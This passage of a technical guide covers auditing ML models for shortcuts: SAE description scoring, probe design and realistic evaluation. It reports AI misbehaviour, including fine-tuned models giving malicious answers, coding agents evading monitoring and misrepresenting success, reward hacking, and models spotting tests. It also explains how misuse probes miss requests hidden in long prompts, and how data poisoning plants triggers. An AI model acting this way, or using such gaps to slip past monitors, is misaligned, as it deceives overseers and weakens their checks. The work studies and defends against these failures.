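| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference except in fuzzing. Drawing a different ten of the 100 strongest sequences mattered far more. For simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw said almost nothing about its score on the next. (The true ratio cannot be negative, but an estimate can be when it is close to zero.)

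A low ICC can have causes other than a faulty procedure. The features may be about equally easy to describe, which makes V_between small, or a feature may deserve a different score on computer code than on Wikipedia. Scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, where the second explanation is less convincing because both are general text.

Researchers often use these scores to decide which sparse autoencoder design is better. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared three designs and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the design and how much from the procedure. The four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent and the design for less than 7 per cent. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus-8B,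 at 11 per cent, but the text collection accounted for 50 per cent there.

Average scores hide much of this variation. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections, but different features scored high each time. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random sets of ten would be expected to. An auditor who inspects only the features with the best descriptions could therefore find a shortcut feature with one draw of examples and miss it with another. Comparing the descriptions would not reveal the problem, because their wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

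The study used one scorer, one layer of each model and at most 267 features per condition, and its variance estimates are approximate. It also measured only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they are right.

### Scoring a description without reading it

A consistent score can still be weak evidence about the description. If every test item contained the same giveaway, scores would be high whichever texts or explainers a researcher chose, so varying them would not expose the problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such giveaways by writing simple rules that ignore both the description and the text.

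The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features with their descriptions and test results. A typical fuzzing test on the site has 20 windows of text that activate the feature and five that do not. Each window is 17 tokens long, and the software cuts the activating ones around the strongest activation. For 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, the strongest activation was on the centre token in 91.3 per cent of the activating windows.

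The number of marked tokens also gives away whether a window activates the feature. In an activating window, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the window's maximum. A non-activating window has no such tokens, so the software marks random ones. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating windows, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark in the activating windows, so non-activating windows have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

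Chen's counting rule answers "no" if a window has exactly as many marks as the non-activating windows in that test, and "yes" otherwise. The measure of success is balanced accuracy,

BA = ½ (share of activating windows answered "yes" + share of non-activating windows answered "no")

If two of the 20 activating windows have the giveaway number of marks, the rule classifies 18 of those 20 and all five non-activating windows correctly, so its balanced accuracy is ½ (0.90 + 1.00) = 0.95. Over 1,001 stored tests, the rule averaged 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

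The rule had an advantage over the language models because Chen gave it the number of marks in the non-activating windows. A second rule uses the largest number of marks in the test as the giveaway. It scored 0.905, and on 500 further features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Gemma-2, a newer model, had too few stored tests to tell whether the second rule beat the language models. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with a version of the software that also reproduced the stored order of the windows.

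Position was just as informative. A rule scored 0.979 by answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked. In simulation, predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for every other token gave a correlation of 0.732 with the actual activations. Given the descriptions, Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, averaged only 0.478 on a smaller sample of the same kind of window.

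Chen also derives a limit on any rule that uses only the marks:

BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating windows. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Matching the distributions makes TV equal to 0, so no rule that uses only the marks can do better than guessing on average.

When Chen did this, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. But the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two language models behind the stored results, changed by only 0.001, so it apparently had not relied on the marks. The other model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used position. It accepted activating windows 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark, though such windows might also be harder to judge. Chen could not test Gemini on the new marks because Google had retired it.

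Jev's simulation scores were lower on ordinary text, where Chen cut 64-token windows with the peak at a random position. The average fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331, and 44 of 49 features scored lower. The difference was associated with the length of the windows rather than the position of the peak. When a further experiment varied the two separately, using 17 tokens instead of 64 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak changed it by −0.006.

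These giveaways affect rankings less than scores. Features that scored well with Jev on the stored windows tended to score well on ordinary text too, with a rank correlation of 0.732. Chen's prespecified test did not show that the centre cue changed the order of features, but the test was weak, because it also failed to detect a cue that Chen had planted in all 200 attempts. Chen also rescored two sparse autoencoders whose published scores differed by 0.03, and matching the marks changed that difference by only 0.004. Published rankings may therefore be right, but a score of 0.84 on such data is not in itself evidence of a good description.

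Chen proposes a stricter standard, under which a scorer should beat the best rule that ignores the description, but no longer do so when given descriptions of other features. On the ordinary text, Jev met this standard against rules based on position. Its average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the right descriptions contained useful information about the features.

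### Features learned from one kind of text

The text collection also affects which features exist to describe. Suppose a direction of length m in the activations is present in a share p of the training tokens. If a sparse autoencoder ignores this direction, the average squared error that its training keeps low rises by about

p · m²

Leaving out a direction of length 5 that occurs in one token in a million adds 0.000025 to an autoencoder's mean squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a direction of length 1 that occurs in one token in a thousand adds 0.001, which is 40 times as much. With few features to spare, the autoencoder will learn the common direction and leave out the rare one, even if the rare one has a large effect on the model's behaviour.

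For *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 research post, researchers trained two sparse autoencoders on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, but one used the Pile and the other used real conversations with chatbots. The researchers then took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction that controls whether the model refuses.

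It took more than 32 features learned from the Pile to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature learned from conversations. The best-matching Pile feature seemed to respond to any mention of harm, while the conversation feature responded mainly at the end of harmful requests. Removing the conversation feature from the model's activations also suppressed refusals more effectively. Harmful requests are rare in the Pile, which fits the calculation above.

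Both autoencoders described the same model, so the choice of text alone obscured a mechanism that the model uses. The text even mattered more than the version of the model. An autoencoder trained on conversations, with activations from the model before its chat training, captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with activations from the finished chat model. The study covered one small model, with one autoencoder for each combination of model version and text.

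Unsuitable text can also add features that tell researchers little about the model. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) warns that autoencoders trained on text unlike the model's own training data often capture quirks of that text. But two analyses can disagree about a model's features even if they used the same examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that, in one case, autoencoders trained on the same model and data but with different random starting values shared only 30 per cent of their features.

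### Web-text features in chat models

Features learned from ordinary text can still be useful in chat. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained autoencoders on general text using six models that had not yet had chat training, then applied them to the chat versions in conversations. The share of activation variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points. About 5 points came from the change of text and the rest from the change of model.

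But a feature's role can change even when reconstruction is good. On tokens where a model's activations differed clearly before and after chat training, Galichin and colleagues found that the two sets of active features overlapped with a Jaccard index of only 0.1 to 0.5. In one model, only five of the 64 features most associated with harmful requests before chat training were still in the top 64 afterward. A description based on the earlier model's activations could therefore miss what activates a feature in the chat model.

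OpenAI researchers had more success with features from pretraining text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. These models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on documents from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that became more active on 44 test prompts.

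In web text, one of these features responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations, it responded to passages that users had flagged as offensive and to prompts asking the model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the altered models' activations made such answers less common. The increase in its activation separated all the misaligned models they compared from the aligned ones.

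The autoencoder had learned the feature from documents, but the feature was still useful in chat, and its descriptions in the two settings were clearly related. But web text alone would not have shown that it responded to role-playing prompts. The researchers had also found the feature using chat prompts, so the audit included inputs close to those on which the models misbehaved.

Wang and colleagues' autoencoder was much larger than the two in the refusal study and was trained on 136 billion tokens instead of 400 million. This may have let it represent rarer concepts, although neither study tested this. They also had an easier task than many auditors would, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it, and the extra training had been brief.

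The same study gives a reason to be careful with short windows. Many of the features it identified encode a property of a long passage, such as sarcasm, but activate on individual tokens with no obvious connection to that property. An explainer given only 17 or 32 tokens might describe the subject matter of the text and miss the tone.

### Probes on short and long inputs

Probes also depend on the examples researchers choose to train them on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts because long ones required a lot of computing resources, but in practice a user may paste a whole code base into the prompt.

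The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average,

s = (1/n) · (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the model's activations at token j, and w is what the probe has learned. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −0.1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 20 × 0.1) / 40 = 2.45

In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it is

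(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 0.1) / 10,000 = −0.09

If the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above 0, it detects the request in the short prompt and misses it in the long one. With these numbers, it misses the request in any prompt longer than 1,020 tokens. The request's tokens still score 5 in the long prompt, but the lower scores of the other tokens outweigh them in the average.

An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others:

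s = (e^a₁ · v₁ + … + e^aₙ · vₙ) / (e^a₁ + … + e^aₙ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and aⱼ determines its weight. Suppose aⱼ is 4 for the tokens of the harmful request and 0 for the rest, so that each harmful token has about 55 times the weight of an ordinary one. The result is then 4.91 for the 40-token prompt and 0.40 for the 10,000-token prompt, so the probe still flags the longer prompt. But in a million-token prompt the result falls to −0.09, because the harmful tokens' extra weight is fixed and too small to offset so many ordinary tokens.

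Taking the maximum avoids the problem, because the highest token score is 5 however long the prompt is. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. If one token in 100,000 does so, independently of the others, then 0.04 per cent of 40-token prompts and nearly every million-token prompt will contain such a token.

Kramár and colleagues tested the trained probes on short requests and on requests surrounded by code from public repositories, using a procedure that produces prompts up to about a million tokens long. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The maximum probe sums the highest scores from several scoring functions.

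| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These results are direct evidence about fixed probes because each probe was given both short and long prompts. The averaging probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts, though it would have seemed adequate in an audit that used only short ones. The maximum probe missed very few long attacks but raised more false alarms, and a version with more scoring functions falsely flagged 82.1 per cent of the long harmless prompts. A better compromise was to take a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and use the highest. This did nearly as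 well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

The examples researchers choose sometimes let a probe or feature detect an easier property than the one they intended. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features for good reasoning. They used answers that language models had written during reinforcement learning, in which software gives each answer a numerical reward. They labelled 1,000 high-reward answers "good" and 1,000 low-reward answers "bad", then ran Llama-3.1-8B on the answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations.

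A subset of the 16,384 features separated the two groups well. The silhouette score is 1 for tight, distant clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.79 for the subset and 0.005 for all the features together. The researchers had chosen the subset because its features differed between the groups, so some separation was bound to appear.

The good and bad answers also differed in simpler ways. Of the good answers, 99 per cent had a boxed final answer, compared with 69 per cent of the bad ones. The good answers were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453, and more of them properly closed their reasoning section. Labelling an answer "good" whenever it had a box would give a balanced accuracy of ½ (0.99 + 0.31) = 0.65 without assessing any reasoning. A classifier that used length, the closed section and the box reached an AUC of 0.70, and one that used the words of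 the answers reached 0.75 on held-out examples.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether an answer is complete. Their results clearly show that the groups differ in more than reasoning, but completeness may not be the main difference. The AUC of 0.70 varied widely between test splits. In cross-validation, the word-based classifier was almost as accurate without digits and words connected with the final answer (0.83) as with them (0.84), so the groups must also have differed in other wording.

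A sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups, even when Nagilla and colleagues selected the 50 features that differed most between groups. So the apparent reasoning features seem to depend on training with these particular answers. Nagilla and colleagues have not trained another autoencoder on unselected answers of the same kind, which they would need to do to find out whether selection by reward was responsible.

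Pairing good and bad answers that are similar in length and all end in a box would stop a new probe from learning to rely on length or the box. But an audit of a probe already in use also needs to include unfinished answers.

### Probes that worked on new inputs

Some probes do keep working when the inputs change. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave a model the task of remembering pairs of words. Each prompt contained eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by a block of random tokens and a request for the action paired with one of the nouns. They trained a probe to read the correct action from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

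The probe was often right when the model answered wrongly. To check that it was not just picking any action from the list, or the most recent one, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. A probe using either cue would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Across 16 models, the probes averaged 37 percentage points above that.

Disagreement between the probe and the model was therefore a sign that the model had made a mistake. The researchers tested this on six models without training the probes any further. They changed the vocabulary, the type of distracting text or the amount of distraction. After each change, disagreement with the probe still identified mistakes better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, by an average of 0.10 AUROC. With two changes at once, the advantage remained in five of the six.

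The task was artificial, and every answer was a single token. The probe's design may also have helped. It used activations only from the end of the question, so extra text could not dilute its score as it diluted the average in Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe.

Sparse autoencoder features do not reliably transfer better than probes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compared how well the two detect whether Gemma 2 recognises that a question is answerable. Probes trained directly on the model's activations did better than the features on questions from the same source as the training examples. On questions from other sources, the features gave inconsistent results.

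## How to run an audit that keeps the cues in

An audit for shortcuts has to test the model people use, on inputs that still contain the cues. The auditor first lists every preprocessing step and samples inputs from deployment. The next steps are to switch each preprocessing step on and off, test the model on the discarded material alone, and insert or remove suspected cues. The auditor then varies the prompts or text collections and reports the whole pipeline. The early parts of the audit take little effort, and their results show where the more demanding parts are worth doing.

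### List what happens to an input

The list has three columns, for training, audit and use, and covers everything that happens to an input before it reaches the model. It should include how examples are chosen and what the software does by default, such as padding an image to make it square. For a language model, it also includes the standing instructions in the prompt and the tools the model can call. Where the columns differ, a step may have been added only for the audit or left out, and that difference could hide a shortcut.

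When people list the preprocessing steps, they tend to forget the ones that a scanner or software library carries out automatically. If a hospital has stored the raw scans and the deployed model's outputs, the auditor can check the list by running the same scans through their own copy of the pipeline. If the outputs don't match, the list is incomplete.

OpenAI used a similar check on the method it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Before releasing a model, the company takes past conversations between users and an older model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write another. The share of bad replies is its forecast of how often the new model will give them after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the forecast for "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4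 was much too low. In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2 after release.

To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and concluded that the error came more from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved, than from using older conversations. An auditor with realistic inputs can therefore still get the wrong answer because another part of the pipeline differs from the real environment.

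### Sample before any filter

Next, the auditor draws deployed inputs at random, before any quality filter, and keeps the ones that the filters would reject. Suppose a cue is present in a share p of deployed inputs. The chance that a random sample of n inputs contains no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below 5 per cent, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a cue appears in 1 per cent of inputs, an auditor needs to sample 299 inputs at random to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If filtering cuts the share to 0.1 per cent, the auditor needs 2,995.

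The cue may be much easier to find among the rejected inputs. Suppose 100,000 scans arrive, 1,000 of them carry the cue, and a filter rejects 5,000. If 95 of the 95,000 remaining scans carry the cue (0.1 per cent), the other 905 are among the rejects and make up 18.1 per cent of them. A random sample of 16 rejects then has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one scan with the cue.

The formula assumes that the inputs are independent. If a cue comes from one ward's portable scanner, 299 scans from a day when that scanner was out of use will not contain it. Sampling over several months and from every site and machine reduces this risk.

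Reviewers can also miss a cue that is in front of them. If a cue is in 1 per cent of inputs and a reviewer recognises it in only one in ten of the explanations where it appears, the chance of noticing it in any one input is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the auditor again needs 2,995 inputs. A single example may not be enough to reveal a pattern either. For a 95 per cent chance of getting at least ten inputs that contain this cue, the auditor needs a sample of about 1,570.

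Real usage data can provide such samples for language models. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. About 2 per cent contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. At that rate, a random sample of 149 sessions would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one severe case of a given one of these behaviours.

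Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The sample excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it would not contain a cue that arrives in an attachment. The study measured how often models misbehaved and did not explain their behaviour, but the same conversations could serve as audit inputs for an explanation method.

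Medical regulators also ask for realistic test data. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, sets out ten principles. Under these, datasets should represent the intended patients, the environment of use and the measurement inputs, and developers should test under clinically relevant conditions and consider possible confounding factors. None of the principles covers whether developers may crop or clean the test data.

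*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a nonbinding draft from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), may be stricter. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* reports that the FDA asks for details of data cleaning only for training data, and interprets this to mean that developers should not clean test data. The FDA also recommends validation data from sites that did not supply the training data. These documents mainly address performance, and a model can perform well on realistic data by using a shortcut that also predicts the label there.

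### When auditors cannot have the raw data

Privacy rules may prevent an outside auditor from receiving raw scans or conversations. One solution is to run the audit where the data are stored and release only aggregate results. OpenAI did this with chats from users who had let it use their data to improve its models, after automatically removing account identifiers and identifiable information. But removing names can also remove a cue, so a hospital should run the model internally on the original scans before anonymising them.

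A hospital can also replace identifying details instead of deleting them. For example, it could swap its code on an X-ray for an invented one in the same typeface and position. This would preserve the cue for a model that reacts to any lettering in that corner, but not for one that has learned the real code.

Public data can stand in for some private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Recent OpenAI models wrote new replies, and the paper compared the rates of bad behaviour in those replies with the rates in private traffic. Predictions from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.44, and predictions from recent private data by a factor of 1.75. But errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviours most closely connected to AI agents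 than for the others, probably because WildChat is mostly short chats.

### Switch each step on and off

The auditor now runs the fixed model on the same inputs with each preprocessing step on and then off. Retraining the model for each version would test something different. With every audit-only step off, the model receives the same input it would in use.

The order matters because steps can overlap. Suppose the preprocessing both blacks out the lettering on a scan and crops away the corner where it appears. If the auditor switches off only the blackout, the crop still removes the lettering and the result doesn't change. Starting from the raw scan and adding one step at a time would reveal the effect of removing the lettering.

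Applying one filter at a time to the raw input can miss a cue that appears twice. If an e-mail has the sender's name in its header and signature, removing either one leaves the other for the model to use. To catch this, the auditor has to start with both filters on and switch off one at a time. Doing both tests for K steps takes 2K + 2 runs per input, or 12 for five steps, and may still leave some combinations untested.

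A useful measure is the average absolute change in the model's predicted probability,

D = (1/N) · Σ |P(after the step) − P(before the step)|

where N is the number of inputs. Averages can hide a rare cue, though. If a cue is in 1 per cent of inputs and removing it changes each of their probabilities by 0.6, D rises by only 0.006. The auditor should therefore look at the inputs that changed most and count how many decisions changed in each class.

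This also reduces computation. Running an image classifier 12 times on each of 1,600 scans takes 19,200 runs, which is usually feasible. The auditor can then compute the more demanding explanations only for the scans that changed most and a random sample of the rest. With a large language model or a circuit search, the auditor may need to test fewer inputs and report the lower chance of finding a rare cue.

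For each selected input, the auditor compares the attribution maps with the preprocessing step on and off. Material that gets high attribution with the step off but is deleted with it on may be a shortcut. Attribution maps can also highlight bright marks that the model does not use, so a change in the model's output is stronger evidence.

An output can also change because the edited image is unlike the images the model was trained on. Masking an equally large area that contains no suspected cue helps separate the effect of the cue from that of the edit. Some preprocessing steps, such as resizing, can't be turned off, but the auditor can try a different method and see whether the model's decisions change.

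### Test the discarded material alone

The auditor should test whether anything a preprocessing step removes predicts the label, such as the corners of an X-ray, the headers of an e-mail or the pauses in a recording. If a step rejects whole inputs, the auditor should also test whether rejection predicts the label. For example, if scans of sicker patients fail a quality check more often, rejection is a cue to the diagnosis.

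Training a new classifier on this material tests only the data, as in the tests on silence. Running the deployed model on it gives more direct evidence, although the model may handle such unusual inputs poorly. If accuracy is high in either test, the auditor knows where to look next.

Low accuracy does not rule out a shortcut. The new classifier may be too simple to detect the cue, or the cue may work only in combination with what the preprocessing step kept. The sample also needs to be large enough. Each patient's scans should all be in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the new classifier may succeed by recognising patients.

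### Insert and remove the suspected cue

The most direct test of whether a model uses a suspected cue is to edit that cue and keep the rest of the input the same. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to a standard image network trained on photographs from the ISIC collection. Coloured calibration patches appeared in 46 per cent of the benign images and none of the malignant ones.

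When the researchers pasted patches into 361 malignant images, the classifier's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detected, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. When they removed the patches from benign images and filled the gaps with generated skin, the same classifier's specificity, the share of benign lesions it classified correctly, fell from 0.999 to 0.788. Removal had a smaller effect because most benign lesions also looked benign without the patch, so an auditor who only removed patches would have underestimated the danger.

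The researchers checked whether the editing itself caused the changes. Filling random areas with generated skin lowered sensitivity only from 0.902 to 0.870. Filling the areas of the malignant images where they had pasted patches also did not cause the large drops, so the patches had not caused those drops just by covering something important.

Nauta and colleagues also retrained the classifier on images from which they had removed the patches. Inserting patches still lowered its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, even though this classifier had little opportunity to learn that patches indicate a benign lesion. The researchers suspect that the patches were unfamiliar to it. A large effect after insertion can therefore overstate how much a model relies on a learned shortcut, so it helps to insert an unfamiliar but meaningless object as a comparison.

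Some cues are too complex to paste into an image. The tool in *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds signs of disease to a real chest X-ray. It first adds random noise to the scan, then uses an image generator to remove the noise, guided by a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". A moderate amount of noise lets the generator add the mass while keeping most of the patient's anatomy.

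Two readers assessed 800 edited scans. About 93 per cent looked realistic, and six of the eight requested conditions appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the scans meant to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because they appeared in only 76 and 70 per cent.

Cooke and colleagues used the tool to test whether models treat one disease as a cue for another. They took scans with no recorded disease, used the tool to add one condition, and ran four existing models on both versions. All four changed their predictions for conditions the researchers had not asked the tool to add. Ark+, the model least affected overall, still ranked scans 20 to 58 percentile points higher for the other conditions after the tool added a lung mass. In another model, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

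These changes are direct evidence about fixed models, but not all of them are errors. The tool often enlarged the heart without being prompted to, in 92 per cent of the scans where it added fluid in the lungs and in 35 to 50 per cent for the other conditions, so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart could be correct. The tool may also leave traces that people cannot see. Running it with a prompt for a healthy scan would help show how much it changes predictions when it adds no disease.

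The researchers then trained a new model on real and edited scans. This largely removed the unwanted responses, but the new model tended to underestimate one condition when another was present. Each edited scan had only one added condition, which introduced a new cue. An auditor who repairs a model with edited images should therefore test whether the repair created new shortcuts.

### Cues that nobody suspects

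Insertion only works if the auditor has a candidate cue to insert. The auditor can look for candidates in random deployed inputs, rejected inputs and large changes between pipelines. When the auditor cannot get inputs with the cue, exposure minimisation can weaken parts of the model that clean data never activate, though it may also remove useful features.

A cue planted on purpose is especially hard to find. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists data poisoning as a source of shortcuts. An attacker could add a mark to training images so that a model learns to link it with a particular label, then wait before using it. Until the attacker uses the mark, p is 0 in deployed inputs, so no sample of them will contain it. The auditor would have to inspect the training data or search the model for unexpected triggers.

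### Vary the prompts and the text

For a language model, the auditor should repeat the tests with different templates, with the long prompts used in practice, and with prompts the model answers incorrectly. For sparse autoencoder features, the auditor should vary both the text collection and the examples drawn from it. Van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring exactly ten activating examples per feature excluded 51 per cent of the otherwise evaluable features in Apertus-8B, so the report should also state how many features any such requirement excluded.

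One proposed stability check is to repeat the evaluation while varying one choice, usually the random draw of examples. The scores fail if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5, or if the highest-scoring features from different runs overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Scores can still pass if every run contains the same shortcut.

More realistic prompts can also change what an audit finds. In Petri, an auditing tool, one language model tests another, the target, by inventing a situation and playing the user and the tools. A third model judges the target's behaviour. Petri is cheap to run, but the target may recognise that the situation is artificial and behave differently. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100 per cent of traditional tests made up mainly of artificial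 examples.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. They studied reward hacking, where a model uses an unintended workaround instead of completing a task. A judge had to pick out the audit from pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. It chose wrongly 32.8 per cent of the time when the auditor had the real material, up from 4.6 per cent without it. The rate of reward hacking in the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not change significantly.

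Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues later got a different result in *Audit tools of the trade* (2026). They gave Petri's auditor an open-source codebase to use as inspiration in one condition, and transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark in another. Three judge models scored reward hacking from 1 to 10. The table gives the average scores, nearly all from 20 audits each.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
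|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Adding the codebase sharply lowered the scores when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were already close to the minimum, so they could not fall much further. The codebase had no consistent effect on the two other behaviours in the study, complying with harmful requests and giving in to a user who supports a bad change.

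Slater and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the drop. The target may use fewer workarounds when a task looks real, in which case the simpler audit exaggerated the problem. Alternatively, the codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, so its situations were less likely to provoke the behaviour and the more realistic audit understated the problem. The judges rated the situations as more realistic in the two pairs where reward hacking fell most, which fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

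The researchers also ran Kissane and colleagues' scenarios with that team's own library of codebases. Reward hacking fell in three of the four pairs on the 10-point scale, but the change was not significant with that team's yes-or-no scoring. The difference in scoring may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, though they also used different models.

The transcripts raised the scores in all four pairs, but most of this effect remained when the auditor received only a summary of the benchmark. The effect disappeared in Kissane and colleagues' scenarios. A single reward-hacking score from such an audit is therefore weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot study. Reporting results with and without the added material would also help readers judge them.

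### Report the pipeline and repeat the audit

A reader can assess an audit only if the report describes how the inputs reached the model. For descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, van der Ben and colleagues propose a five-item checklist.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Text collection | Its name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | The number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
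| Draws | The number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | The model's name and version |
| Stability | The intraclass correlation, the overlap between top features, or both |

The list omits the model that scores the descriptions and the length of the text windows, and both are worth adding. An audit for shortcuts should also report the three-column list of steps, the number of inputs each filter rejected and the exact version of the audited model. If the auditor could not examine the rejected inputs, the report should say so.

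The audit needs repeating after any change to the model or to anything that affects its inputs, such as a new scanner, a different system prompt or an update to image-resizing software. IMDRF asks developers to monitor medical devices in use and to control the risks of retraining them. In the United States, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers planning changes to a device's AI software in advance. Such a plan would be a natural place to state which changes require a new audit.

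### An audit of an X-ray classifier

This example and its numbers are invented. A group of hospitals uses a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. An earlier audit found that the classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lungs. A new auditor starts by listing the preprocessing steps.

| Step | Training | Earlier audit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject unclear scans | No | Yes | No |
| Black out lettering | No | Yes | No |
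| Crop to the lungs | No | Yes | No |
| Adjust contrast | Old software | Old software | New software |
| Shrink to 224 by 224 pixels | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The earlier audit included three steps that the deployed pipeline does not use, and the contrast software has changed since training. When the auditor runs stored scans through a copy of the deployed pipeline, the outputs match the recorded ones, so this list of differences seems complete.

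The auditor then draws 1,600 raw scans from all the hospitals over six months. This is enough for a 95 per cent chance of including at least ten examples of a cue that appears in 1 per cent of scans. The old quality filter would have rejected 80 of these scans, but the auditor keeps them all.

Blacking out the lettering changes the classifier's decision for 13 of the 24 scans marked "PORTABLE" and 8 of the other 1,576. Radiographers add this word when they use a bedside machine. The quality filter would have rejected 20 of the 24 marked scans because patients in bed are difficult to position.

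Switching off the blackout but not the crop would have changed no decisions, because the crop also removes the word. Switching between the old and new contrast software changes five decisions, none of them for scans with the word. The auditor records this and investigates the lettering first.

Doctors find pneumonia in 10 of the 24 bedside scans. The classifier identifies all 10 when the word is visible, but it also raises 12 false alarms. When the word is blacked out, it identifies 7 and raises 2 false alarms. The heatmaps of the raw scans highlight the word, but they also highlight the letter "L" on many other scans, where removing it rarely changes the decision, so the heatmaps alone could not have shown which lettering mattered.

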